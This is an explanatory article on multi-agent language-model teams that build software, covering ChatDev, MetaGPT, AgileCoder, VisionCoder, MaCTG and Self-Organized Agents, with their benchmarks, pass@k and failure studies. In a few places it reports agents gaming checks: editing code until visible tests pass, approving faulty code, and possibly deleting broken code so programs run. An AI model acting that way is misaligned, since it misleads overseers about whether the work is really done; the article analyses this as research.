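# Multi-agent language-model teams that build software by splitting projects into modules and functions

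## From single functions to whole projects

Multi-agent coding teams are groups of language models, each with its own job, that build software together. A person describes a project in ordinary language. Some models divide it into parts, others write and test the parts, and the team joins them into a program that runs. Researchers began publishing such systems in 2023, when models could often write a short function correctly but seldom a complete application. The central question is whether dividing the work produces better programs than leaving all of it to one model.

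### How a model writes a function

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*, write the task as maximising P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. The training text includes a great deal of public source code, so the model can continue a program as well as a sentence. A programmer types the first line of a function and a sentence describing what it should do, and the model adds likely tokens one at a time, each based on all the text so far, until the function ends.

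Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how often a language model writes a correct function. They gave Codex, a GPT model with extra training on Python code from GitHub, 164 hand-written problems known as HumanEval. One of the easy problems is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. They checked each answer with unit tests, which call the function with known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt. Writing single functions has since become close to routine. In *CodeEval* (2026), GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, scored 90.5% on 602 Python problems.

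In an early test from the same 2021 work, Chen and colleagues measured how Codex's pass rate changed as a request grew. They chained simple text operations, such as converting a string to lower case or removing every third character, into one description. Each added operation cut the pass rate by roughly a factor of two to three. At a factor of two, four more operations reduce it to a sixteenth of the original rate. A human programmer who can chain two such steps can chain ten. Codex is long obsolete, and its numbers can't be assumed to hold for current models. But a software project is a very long chain of requirements, and the first coding teams used models with a milder form of the same weakness.

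### Why a project is harder

Suppose somebody wants a program that reads a bank statement, sorts each purchase into a category such as food or rent, and prints the monthly total for each category. Any current model could write this program in one go, but it is a useful example because its parts are easy to picture.

One difficulty with larger programs is the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. The expense program fits comfortably, but Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code as Agent Harness* that an entire codebase, a long working history and the records of past test runs do not. The requirements alone can be long. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a set of 104 tasks that each ask for a complete Python library, the requirements documents average about 18,800 tokens. Performance can also suffer well before the window is full. In *When Are Parallel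 Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) use "context rot" to describe long runs in which the conversation grows and the model keeps making small edits to the same code with little improvement.

The connections between parts can also fail. If the code that reads the statement stores amounts in pence and the code that prints the report treats them as pounds, each part can pass its own tests while every total comes out a hundred times too large. The number of pairs that might disagree in this way grows from three with three parts to 190 with twenty. *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues, 2026) lists brittle integration across files among the known weaknesses that get worse in whole repositories, along with limited context, trouble with build tools, and hallucination.

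In ordinary text, a hallucination is fluent output that is false or makes no sense. In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) also use the term for source code that is incomplete, will not run, or fails to meet the requirements. In the expense program, a model might omit refunds, add a currency conversion that nobody requested, or call a library function that does not exist. Earlier mistakes do more damage because later work builds on them. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) use the term "cascading hallucinations" for cases where one model's errors pass into the next model's input. If a program needs twenty functions and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows why designers of these teams want to test each function before joining it to the others.

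The case for teams used to rest on the claim that a single model can typically produce functions but not projects, and *MaCTG* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from this premise. The claim is now much weaker. When NL2Repo-Bench appeared in December 2025, even the strongest agents passed fewer than 40% of its tests on average. By November 2026, Lyu and colleagues had measured 67.7% for a single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 tasks drawn at random from the same benchmark. Since one agent can now build much of a project, the case for a team depends on whether it can build more of the project or build it at lower cost.

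### Agents, prompts and the software around them

A language model on its own receives text, produces text and stops. An agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and sometimes tools, and that a program calls repeatedly to work on a task. It can write code, receive any resulting error message, and try again.

An agent's role comes from a role prompt, a fixed block of text that precedes everything else the model receives. Hong and colleagues give each agent a name, a profile, a goal and a list of constraints. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) uses simpler prompts for its lead and workers. The lead's prompt describes a senior software engineer who breaks down, assigns and reviews the work but is forbidden to edit files. The worker's prompt describes a skilled software engineer who should contact the lead when blocked. Both prompts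 can go to copies of the same model, in which case the lead and the worker differ only in their instructions and permissions.

The expense program divides naturally into three modules. A module is a part of a program with one responsibility, usually a file or a group of functions. Here one module reads the statement, one assigns categories and one prints the report. Each module contains functions, and a function has a signature: its name, its inputs and its outputs, with their types. The report module might contain

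`monthly_totals(purchases: list[dict]) -> dict[str, float]`

which takes a list of purchases and returns a number for each category. A team can fix this line before anyone has written the body of the function. Whoever writes the code that calls `monthly_totals` then already knows what to pass in and what will come back. The signature does not settle everything, though. A `float` can hold pounds as easily as pence, so the description that accompanies it matters too.

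Decomposition divides the project description into modules and the modules into functions. Assembly combines the finished functions into modules and the modules into the final program.

All of this depends on ordinary software called the harness. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the model as selecting actions and the harness as executing them, returning the results, and tracking files and the state of the run. When an agent writes `monthly_totals`, it produces only text. The harness saves that text to a file, runs the tests and sends any error message back to the agent. In a team, the harness also passes information between agents. Published diagrams sometimes do not clearly separate the harness from the agents. For example, they show the "test executor" in the AgentCoder system as an agent, but Fu and colleagues note that it is a plain Python script with no language model.

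### Decision-makers, implementers and two ways to divide the work

The names for the two main kinds of agent come from VisionCoder, a system that appeared in October 2024. Decision-maker agents plan the project, divide it, check the results and assemble them. Implementer agents write or test code to a specification they are given. For the expense program, a decision-maker would choose the three modules and write the signature of `monthly_totals`. The implementer would get that signature and a short description, and would not need to know how the bank lays out its statements. The design deals with limited context by keeping assignments this narrow.

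Some teams instead divide the work by stage of development. In these phase-based teams, one agent designs the whole expense program, another writes all of it, and a third tests all of it. ChatDev (July 2023) and MetaGPT (August 2023) are the best-known examples. A module-based team divides the work by parts of the program, so one implementer may work on the report while another works on the categories. Zhao and colleagues object that a phase-based team gives all the work in a stage to a single agent, and that this can still be too much for one agent.

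The idea of splitting projects into modules is older than VisionCoder, which appeared in October 2024. In *CodePori* (February 2024), a Manager agent breaks a project description into modules for other agents to write. In *Self-Organized Agents* (April 2024), "Mother" agents create "Child" agents and give them functions to complete. VisionCoder's successor, MaCTG, followed in 2025, and the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) published it in April 2026.

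During 2026 the leader-and-worker form became common. In *CodeTeam* (June 2026), several Architect agents draft competing designs before Developer agents write any code. In AECP (October 2026), a leader agent turns the specification into a module plan and assigns each module exactly one owner. By then commercial products also used this form. In OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, a main agent can hand parts of a task to subagents that run in parallel.

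The papers use different words for much the same division of labour:

| System | Decision-maker agents | Implementer agents |
|---|---|---|
| *CodePori* | Manager | Dev |
| *Self-Organized Agents* | Mother | Child |
| VisionCoder | decision-maker | implementer |
| MaCTG | Planners (Team Leader, Module Leader, Function Coordinator) | Executors (Coder, Tester) |
| *CodeTeam* | Architect | Developer, QA |
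| AECP | leader | worker |
| Codex, as Lyu and colleagues describe it | main agent | subagent |

The match is loose in places. A Mother agent writes its own function and delegates only the smaller functions inside it. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) includes a lead prompt that reserves the interfaces, the integration points and any indivisible core for the lead, which makes the lead an implementer for part of the run. Phase-based and module-based teams also overlap. Dong and colleagues class CodePori as a pipeline because its agents act in a fixed order, even though its Manager divides the project by module. MaCTG also divides work by module, but it still plans first and assembles last. A practical way to distinguish the two types is to check whether a single implementer receives one stage of work on the whole program or one part of the program.

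### Two measures of success

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce a correct program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The measure pass@k allows for this. It is the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs is correct. Chen and colleagues gave the estimator that later papers, MetaGPT and MaCTG among them, adopted. Generate n programs for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c programs that are correct. Then

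pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts every possible selection of k programs from the n. The numerator counts the selections that contain only wrong ones. Their ratio is the chance of drawing nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

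Take n = 5 and c = 2, so that two programs out of five work:

- pass@1 = 1 − C(3,1)/C(5,1) = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4
- pass@2 = 1 − C(3,2)/C(5,2) = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7
- pass@5 = 1 − C(3,5)/C(5,5) = 1 − 0/1 = 1

The last value is 1 because only three programs are wrong, so any five must include a correct one. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of treating 0.4 as the true success rate and computing 1 − (1 − 0.4)^k is biased. For k = 2, it gives 0.64 rather than 0.7.

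A high pass@5 overstates how useful a model is to someone who can't tell which of the five programs is correct. Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs per problem with a refined version of Codex, and at least one was correct on 77.5% of the HumanEval problems. When they kept only the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it was correct on 44.5% of the problems.

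For whole repositories, researchers more often report the hidden-test pass rate, which is the share of tests the finished program passes when the agents haven't seen them. NL2Repo-Bench uses the original library's test suite. If the expense program came with 40 hidden tests and passed 30, it would score 75%. Hiding the tests matters because an agent that can run them can just keep editing until they pass. Without them, it has to judge for itself when the program is finished, as a developer working from a written description would.

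Partial credit is also practical. On hard tasks almost no run passes every test, so an all-or-nothing score would nearly always be zero and could not distinguish one system from another. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still uses the strict rule and rewards a repository only if every test passes. The two rules can give very different results. CodeTeam passed an average of 48.24% of the tests on NL2Repo-Bench, yet none of the 520 attempts by all the systems in that comparison produced a library that passed all of its tests. A pass@1 of 70% means that about seven programs in ten are correct, whereas a team can reach a hidden-test pass rate of 70% without producing a single correct program.

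## ChatDev and MetaGPT divide the work by phase

ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company. Their agents have job titles and follow the waterfall model, in which a team finishes designing before coding and finishes coding before testing. The systems differ mainly in how agents pass their work on. ChatDev's agents talk in pairs, while MetaGPT's agents write documents and store them where the other agents can find them.

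### One request through ChatDev

*Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the ChatDev paper, shows parts of a run that begins with a one-line request for a basic game of Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. ChatDev has seven roles: a chief executive, a chief product officer, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a code reviewer, a tester and an art designer. All seven run on the same model, GPT-3.5 in the original experiments, and differ only in their role prompts.

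ChatDev's harness works through a fixed sequence of subtasks, which Qian and colleagues call a chat chain. Each subtask goes to two agents, an instructor that states what it needs and an assistant that proposes a solution. They exchange messages until they agree. One of them then sends a fixed marker followed by the decision, and the harness moves on to the next subtask. If the agents agree but omit the marker, the harness opens a fresh chat in which the assistant has to summarise what they decided.

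For the Gomoku game, the chief executive and the product officer decide on a desktop application. The chief executive and the technology officer then choose Python and the games library Pygame. In the coding phase, the technology officer tells the programmer to write the whole program. The programmer names three classes (bundles of data and functions) for the board, the rules and the window, then writes the files. The art designer lists the pictures the game needs, an external image generator makes them, and the programmer adds them to the window.

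Testing starts with a reviewer who reads the code without running it. Here the reviewer finds two unfinished functions, one that should detect a winner and one that should detect a full board, and the programmer completes them. The program then crashes when run because one file uses a class it never imported. The tester identifies the missing import from the error message and tells the programmer what to change. In the last phase, the agents write a user manual and a list of the libraries the game needs.

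Vague instructions cause mistakes in these chats. A programmer told to complete every unfinished function may also fill in functions that should stay empty. To prevent this, the two agents in the first version of ChatDev swap roles for a turn to work out which functions are unfinished, then swap back so that the instructor can name them. Qian and colleagues made this a general rule in the version they published in 2024. Before formally answering, the assistant must ask the instructor for any missing detail, such as the exact name of a library, and it can ask several times.

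The rule makes the agents talk before they guess, but it adds no information about what the user wants, because the instructor is the same model with a different role prompt. If the request doesn't say whether the Gomoku game needs a computer opponent, the instructor's answer is also a guess. ChatDev optionally lets a person comment on the program during testing.

Within a chat, each agent sees all the earlier messages. Between subtasks, the harness passes on only the solutions, such as the choice of language and the latest version of the code. This keeps the prompts short, but details can be lost. In the Gomoku run, for example, the agents in the design chat recommended Python with Pygame but recorded only "Python" as their decision. Under the coding instruction, the programmer then had to choose a suitable library for the window, and the published code uses tkinter instead. At the end,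 the agents listed both libraries as requirements, along with pandas, a data-analysis library with no obvious use in a board game. The installation command in the manual would fail because tkinter comes with Python and Python's package installer can't download it.

### What ChatDev's scores measured

For the first version, Qian and colleagues ran ChatDev on 70 requests from an existing collection. The programs averaged about four code files and 132 lines and cost roughly 30 US cents each to produce. About 87% of them ran. Half of the failures occurred because the model reached its output limit before finishing the program. The other half came from outside libraries that were missing or had the wrong version.

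The 2024 version has a larger test, with 1,200 short software descriptions in areas such as education, work and games. It uses four measures:

- Completeness is the share of programs with no placeholder code, such as a function whose body is only the word `pass`.
- Executability is the share of programs that compile and run.
- Consistency is the similarity between the request and the code. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a·b / (|a||b|). It reaches 1 when they point in the same direction.
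- Quality is the product of the other three.

Multiplying ChatDev's three scores gives 0.56 × 0.88 × 0.80, or about 0.40. The baselines were MetaGPT and the single-agent system GPT-Engineer.

| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| MetaGPT | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| ChatDev | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

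Most of ChatDev's lead comes from executability, as one would expect, since it runs its programs and fixes crashes. The three systems score almost the same on consistency.

Qian and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what each contributed. When they stopped the process after the first draft of the code, quality was 0.25. Completing the unfinished functions raised it to 0.37, code review did not change it, and running and repairing the program raised it to 0.40. Without the rule about asking for missing detail, quality fell to about 0.31. Removing the role descriptions from the prompts lowered quality the most, to a little over half of the full system's score.

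In the ablation figures, completeness fell from 0.63 just after the step that fills in unfinished functions to 0.56 at the end, while executability rose from 0.74 to 0.88. Some repairs may have got a program running by removing code that didn't work.

None of the four measures tests whether a program behaves correctly. A Gomoku game that fails to detect a diagonal line of five can still have no placeholders, run without crashing and be full of words about boards and stones, so it would score as well as a correct game. So would the expense program whose totals are a hundred times too large. Qian and colleagues also asked human judges to compare programs in pairs, and the judges preferred ChatDev's to MetaGPT's 88% of the time. When GPT-4 made the comparisons, it preferred ChatDev's only 57% of the time. Human preference is probably a better measure of behaviour than the other scores, but nobody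 ran a fixed set of tests.

### MetaGPT replaces conversation with documents

Hong and colleagues compare free conversation between agents to the game of telephone, in which a message changes a little each time somebody repeats it. MetaGPT's agents instead fill in documents with a set format. Each of the five roles uses what the earlier ones produced.

The Product Manager turns the user's request into a requirements document with goals, user stories (short statements of what a user wants to do and why) and a list of requirements. The Architect uses this document to write a design with a list of files, the data structures, the interface definitions and a diagram of which part calls which. The Project Manager lists each code file as a separate task. The Engineer writes the files, and the QA Engineer writes tests for them.

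In the expense program, the Architect's design would contain the signature of `monthly_totals`. It could also state that amounts are in pence, but the Architect might omit this.

MetaGPT's agents put their documents in a shared message pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts work once they have all arrived. The Architect, for example, waits for the requirements document and can ignore the test reports. ChatDev passes information along a fixed chain from one pair of agents to the next, whereas any MetaGPT agent can go back to an original document without relying on another agent's summary.

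MetaGPT also runs code. The Engineer writes unit tests, runs them, compares any error with the requirements and the design, and tries again up to three times. Hong and colleagues added this step because agents in the first versions had reviewed faulty code and approved it. The step raised the pass rate by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

The documents help only if agents use them, and a published example shows a lapse. The Engineer has written a class called `ColorPicker` in `color_picker.py`, the name given in the file list. The QA Engineer's test file contains a comment suggesting that the class could be moved into a file of that name, and the line that would import it is commented out. As printed, the test would stop at the first use of `ColorPicker`.

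To evaluate whole programs, Hong and colleagues wrote 70 software requests and used seven of them for the main comparison. Human raters scored each program from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. MetaGPT's programs were also about three times as long, at 251 lines against 78, and needed fewer corrections by hand, 0.83 per program against 2.5. Each paper reports that its own system beats the other, on tasks its authors chose and measures they defined. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, but neither is good evidence about which system is better.

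An ablation on two tasks suggests that the planning roles matter. An Engineer working alone scored 1.0, and its programs needed ten corrections. Adding a Product Manager, an Architect and a Project Manager raised the score to 4.0 and reduced the corrections to 2.5. Leaving out only the Architect lowered the score to 2.0, although the programs were slightly longer. Two tasks are a very small sample, and a score of 1.0 means the lone Engineer never produced a working program, which suggests a weak baseline.

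The choice of baseline also affects MetaGPT's best-known result, a score of 85.9% on HumanEval with GPT-4. Hong and colleagues compared this with the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 alone, a gain of 19 points. But in their own runs, GPT-4 alone averaged 72.4% with a plain request and 81.2% when a script extracted the code cleanly from the reply. MetaGPT's gain over the 81.2% baseline is about five points.

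### Where each system divides the program

A phase-based team still has to split the program into files. In ChatDev, the programmer does this in a single reply, naming the classes and then writing all of them. The technology officer only gives an instruction in that chat, and the reviewer and the tester send comments. The programmer writes all the code and makes every repair. If a reply reaches its length limit, the program is left incomplete, which caused half of the failures in the first evaluation.

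MetaGPT divides the program earlier, listing the files and a task for each before the Engineer starts, so it splits the work by parts as well as by phase. Individual agents still have a lot to do. One Architect has to work out the structure of the whole program in a single design, and the full team in the ablation has one Engineer, who handles all the files in turn.

This overload, which Zhao and colleagues object to, also affects checking. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that large projects are hard for ChatDev's reviewer and tester, because defects are difficult to find in so much code. Adding roles doesn't relieve this, because a second reviewer would have to read the same program.

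Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2024) say in *AgileCoder* that ChatDev and MetaGPT often load the entire codebase into the model, which stops working once the code outgrows the context window. Their system keeps the phases but makes each pass through them smaller.

### Shorter cycles and other processes

AgileCoder borrows from agile development, in which a team builds software in short rounds called sprints and reconsiders its plan after each one. A Product Manager writes a list of everything the program needs, and a Scrum Master (the agile term for the person who keeps the process on track) comments on it. Each sprint covers some items from the list and goes through planning, coding, testing and review. The next sprint builds on the code from the last one. For the expense program, one sprint might produce code that reads the bank statement and prints a plain list of purchases, and the next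 might add categories.

The harness also keeps a graph of the code, in which each node is a file and each edge records that one file imports another. Suppose `report.py` imports `categories.py`, which imports `statement.py`. If the Developer changes `categories.py`, then `report.py` might break too, so the Tester writes tests for both. `statement.py` doesn't depend on the change and needs no new test. The harness also uses the graph to order the tests, with `categories.py` before `report.py`, so that an error shows up in the file that caused it. When a program crashes, the harness uses the error message and the graph to choose which files to show the Developer, instead of showing the whole codebase. Ordinary software builds the graph by reading import statements, so the graph doesn't depend on a model's memory of what it wrote.

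With GPT-3.5, AgileCoder solved 70.5% of HumanEval, compared with 62.8% for MetaGPT and 61.8% for ChatDev. GPT-3.5 alone scored 60.3% in the same table, so MetaGPT and ChatDev added very little. On MBPP, ChatDev raised GPT-3.5's score from 52.2% to 74.8% but lowered Claude 3 Haiku's from 80.4% to 71.0%. Both benchmarks test single functions, which a team has little reason to divide, but the Haiku result shows that the extra conversation can lower scores.

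AgileCoder changes several things at once, so its scores can't show whether the sprints help. In *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025) varied the process more directly by setting up three processes in MetaGPT: waterfall, with no way back to an earlier phase; agile, with sprints; and the V-model, which pairs each stage of development with a matching stage of testing, so that acceptance tests check the software against the requirements and unit tests check the code. They built 11 small programs, including a snake game and an expense tracker, with each process and each of four models, for a total of 132 runs. Human testers then tried the results.

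| Process | Median files | Median lines of code | Median time (seconds) | Median share of manual tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | 13 | 475 | 118 | 100% |
| V-model | 19 | 934 | 226 | 90% |
| Agile | 37 | 578 | 450 | 40% |

A median of 100% means that at least half of the waterfall programs failed every manual test. The statistical evidence for agile's advantage is weak, although its results look far better and sprints plausibly help by giving the agents a chance to correct earlier work. The p-value for the difference in failed tests is 0.041, meaning that if the process made no difference, a result at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time. Ha and colleagues tested five outcomes, so one such result is not very surprising. Their analysis also treats the runs as independent, although all of them come from the same 11 projects. They call agile's advantage in quality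 tentative. The evidence for the differences in size and time is much stronger.

Changing the process did little to spread the work among the agents. In all three versions, the Developer agent both writes code and directs the order in which the others act.

### Why these teams fail

Scores on finished programs don't show where a run went wrong. To find out, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did. The first version, from March 2025, covers about 150 traces from five systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. The traces average more than 15,000 lines each.

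The researchers started without a list of expected failures. They read traces, described each problem they found and grouped similar problems together. Then three annotators independently labelled five traces with the draft list to see whether they would agree. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces, so two annotators who nearly always write "absent" will agree most of the time even if neither can recognize the failures.

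Agreement between the annotators was poor in the first round, with a kappa of 0.24. They rewrote the definitions, split some categories and merged others, and then reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. OpenAI's o1 language model labelled the remaining traces. With worked examples in its prompt, it matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, so the published shares are based largely on labels that miss some failures.

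The final list has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The percentages are shares of all the failures found, across the five systems:

- Specification and system design (37.2%) covers agents that ignore the task's requirements or their own role, repeat steps they have already done, or don't recognise when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents (31.4%) covers agents that fail to pass on information, ignore what another agent told them, or don't ask when something is unclear.
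- Verification and termination (31.4%) covers runs that end too early and checks that are missing, incomplete or wrong.

Several of these failures also occurred in the Gomoku run. Losing the choice of Pygame was a failure to pass on information, and approving a program because it no longer crashes is an incomplete check. By the time *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, the collection had grown to more than 1,600 traces from seven systems.

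Cemri and colleagues also measured how often each system did what the task asked. On ProgramDev, a set of programming tasks, ChatDev succeeded 25% of the time and MetaGPT 66%. A later version of the study puts ChatDev at 33%, so these figures should be treated as approximate. ChatDev's own evaluation, in which 88% of programs ran, used different tasks and models. Even so, because the original measures were weak, one would expect a large gap between how many programs run and how many do their job.

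Cemri and colleagues then tried to improve ChatDev without changing the model. Rewriting the role prompts, partly to stop a junior agent from closing a discussion too early, raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. They then replaced the one-way chain with a loop, so that work could go back for correction until the technology officer confirmed that the reviewers' points had been addressed. That version reached 40.6%. The percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 tasks, which would make the total improvement five programs.

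Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't remove these failures, and they compare the teams to human organisations that fail despite having capable members. The redesigns support the claim that organisation matters, since results improved with the same model, although ChatDev still failed on about three tasks in five with the best redesign. The claim about better models is a conjecture. Testing it would require putting stronger models into the same teams, and the March 2025 results come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.

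## Splitting a project into modules and functions

VisionCoder uses three kinds of decision-maker agent to plan a project before coding begins. A Team Leader divides the project into modules, a Module Leader divides each module into functions, and a Function Coordinator writes the function signatures. Each agent makes the plan more specific, so none of them has to turn a sentence of English into a full list of typed functions in one step.

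*VisionCoder* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea of a tree from Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the best one. In Tree of Thoughts the model can abandon a bad branch and try another, but in VisionCoder every branch has to work because they are all parts of the same program.

### What each planner receives and returns

VisionCoder's Team Leader receives the user's request in ordinary language and returns a list of modules, with the scope and purpose of each. It also chooses a Docker image, a packaged environment with the necessary software already installed. VisionCoder comes with several of these environments, each containing the libraries for a different kind of image processing. The team runs all its code inside the chosen environment, so a faulty program can't damage the computer it runs on.

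For each module, a Module Leader then receives the module's name, a short description and the user's original request, and returns a list of functions. It still describes the functions in ordinary language, but it has to define each function's inputs and outputs.

The Function Coordinator receives the request, the module plan and the function descriptions. It returns signatures in code, with a type for every input and output. Because it handles all the functions in the module together, it can make their inputs and outputs compatible. For example, if one function returns a list of numbers, the function that uses the result should accept a list of numbers.

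The harness keeps the request and all intermediate plans in a shared store called the thought pool, where the lower agents get their background information. This protects against losses like the one in ChatDev's Gomoku run, where the choice of Pygame disappeared between two chats. If a Team Leader's description of a module leaves out a library that the user asked for, the Module Leader can still find it in the original request.

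### The licence-plate project

Zhao and colleagues follow one request through the whole system. The user gives the location of a photograph and asks for a program to "automatically detect and recognize the car license plate" in it. The user adds that the program can use EasyOCR, a Python library that extracts text from images, but doesn't mention modules or explain how to find a licence plate.

VisionCoder divides an example licence-plate project into three modules with two functions each. The MaCTG paper also uses a licence-plate project as an example, and its three modules are image preprocessing, plate detection and character recognition.

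The descriptions and function names in the rest of this example are illustrations, not VisionCoder's own output. The Team Leader might describe the detection module as "find the plate in the prepared image and cut it out". The Module Leader could turn this into two functions. One takes a greyscale image and returns the position and size of the plate. The other takes the image and the position, and returns a smaller image that contains only the plate. The Function Coordinator could then write the first function's signature as

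`find_plate(grey: np.ndarray) -> tuple[int, int, int, int]`

Here `np.ndarray` is an array of numbers, the usual way to store an image in Python, and the four integers describe a rectangle. The full plan might look like this:

| Module | Illustrative signature | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| Image preprocessing | `load_grey(path: str) -> np.ndarray` | Opens the photograph and removes the colour |
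| Image preprocessing | `smooth(grey: np.ndarray) -> np.ndarray` | Blurs small specks that could confuse detection |
| Plate detection | `find_plate(grey: np.ndarray) -> tuple[int, int, int, int]` | Finds the rectangle that contains the plate |
| Plate detection | `crop_plate(grey: np.ndarray, box: tuple[int, int, int, int]) -> np.ndarray` | Cuts out the rectangle |
| Character recognition | `read_parts(plate: np.ndarray) -> list[str]` | Uses EasyOCR to read the pieces of text |
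| Character recognition | `join_parts(parts: list[str]) -> str` | Joins the pieces into one plate number |

The types don't fully specify the data, as with pence and pounds in the expense program. The four integers could mean left, top, width and height, or left, top, right and bottom. Both functions that use them belong to the detection module, so a single Function Coordinator writes both signatures and can choose one meaning. Agreeing on a meaning is harder between modules. Colour and greyscale images are both `np.ndarray`, but a colour image has three numbers per pixel and a greyscale image has one. If the preprocessing module returned a colour image, its type would match what `find_plate` expects, but `find_plate` could still crash. Different Module Leaders plan these two modules, and each sees only its own module's description and the user's request.

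### How many parts to create

VisionCoder tells the Team Leader to create as few modules as possible and the Module Leader to create as few functions as possible. Fewer modules are easier to join and test, and less likely to duplicate each other's work. In the licence-plate project, a Team Leader that split the work too finely could create separate modules for loading the photograph, removing the colour, blurring it and finding edges. Each would contain little more than one library call, and two might both remove the colour.

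VisionCoder also has a knowledge base, which Zhao and colleagues built from 50 questions. It covers how to break down and carry out standard image-processing operations. VisionCoder uses retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the knowledge base for material related to the current request and adds what it finds to the agent's prompt. Without the knowledge base, the Team Leader tended to produce too many modules with overlapping jobs, despite the instruction.

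The Team Leader made the opposite error when a request was very brief, putting everything into a single module. One Module Leader then has to plan the whole project, and the team loses much of the benefit of dividing the work.

The knowledge base also makes VisionCoder more specialised than its general design suggests, because its examples help the Team Leader with the kind of project the system was built for. A team writing accounting software would need different examples, and without them it might divide projects as badly as VisionCoder did without its knowledge base.

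### MaCTG drafts a plan and then extends it

MaCTG keeps VisionCoder's three kinds of planner but creates agents only once the plan requires them. If the Team Leader defines three modules, the harness creates three Module Leaders. A simple project usually needs only one module, so its team is a chain with one agent at each planning level. According to the MaCTG paper, a drawback of this flexibility is that plans can vary slightly between runs, even for the same request.

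Each planner also works in two steps. If T is the set of tasks that a planner receives, it first writes a preliminary plan:

P⁽⁰⁾ = F_init(T)

It then extends this plan using C, its current context, which includes the original assignment:

P⁽¹⁾ = F_ext(P⁽⁰⁾, C)

F_init and F_ext stand for the language model's reasoning at each step. The first step produces a rough plan, and the second completes it and puts it into the format the next agent requires. For the detection module, a draft might be "find the outline of the plate, then crop the image". The extended plan might add the inputs and outputs of both functions and state what to return when the photograph contains no plate. MaCTG also adds the other planners' plans to C, so that neighbouring modules are more likely to match.

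The second step seems to help. Removing it lowered MaCTG's pass@1 from 83.3% to 61.1% on BCVPP, the MaCTG researchers' collection of 90 image-processing projects. The loss was about three percentage points on simple projects and 26 on medium ones, as one would expect if a second look matters mainly when there is something to plan. But the second step also fixes the format of the plan, so part of the loss may have come from leaving the next agent with instructions that were harder to use.

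### Splitting a function while writing it

VisionCoder and MaCTG finish the plan before writing any code. In *Self-Organized Agents*, an agent divides the work by writing code that calls functions which don't exist yet.

One of its examples is a function called `is_sum_of_odds_ten`, which checks whether the odd numbers in a list add up to ten. A Mother agent receives a description of the function and some tests. It then writes a skeleton, which might look like this (the function names are from the example, and the code is an illustration):

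```
def is_sum_of_odds_ten(numbers):
    odds = get_odd_numbers(numbers)
    return sum_of_numbers(odds) == 10
```

Neither `get_odd_numbers` nor `sum_of_numbers` exists at this point. The system writes a description and tests for each function and gives them to two new agents, which write the functions without seeing the body of the Mother's function. The language model determines how many functions are delegated. A new agent can also be a Mother and delegate further, until the tree reaches a fixed depth. In the experiments the limit was two levels, so one Mother delegated to a single layer of Child agents.

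Once all the functions are written, the harness combines them and runs the original tests. The Mother revises its code first. Each Child then revises its own function using the Mother's feedback and the Mother's code from before and after its revision. This can happen up to eight times.

The method doesn't need a separate Function Coordinator to set each missing function's name and inputs, because the Mother's code already contains a call to that function. But the Mother has to commit to a way of dividing the problem before any agent has worked on the details. Agents in different branches also don't see each other's work, so two of them could write the same helper function. Finally, the method needs a single top function to start from, which the licence-plate program has but a library of fifty functions for other programmers does not.

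With GPT-3.5, Self-Organized Agents scored 71.4% on HumanEval, about eight problems more than the 66.5% scored by Reflexion, a single agent that also revises its code after testing it. Self-Organized Agents also produced more code in total, although each agent handled less, and the paper treats this as evidence that the method can scale to large programs. That isn't very convincing, because writing a longer answer to the same short HumanEval problem doesn't make it better. The paper acknowledges that the method still needs testing on real software projects.

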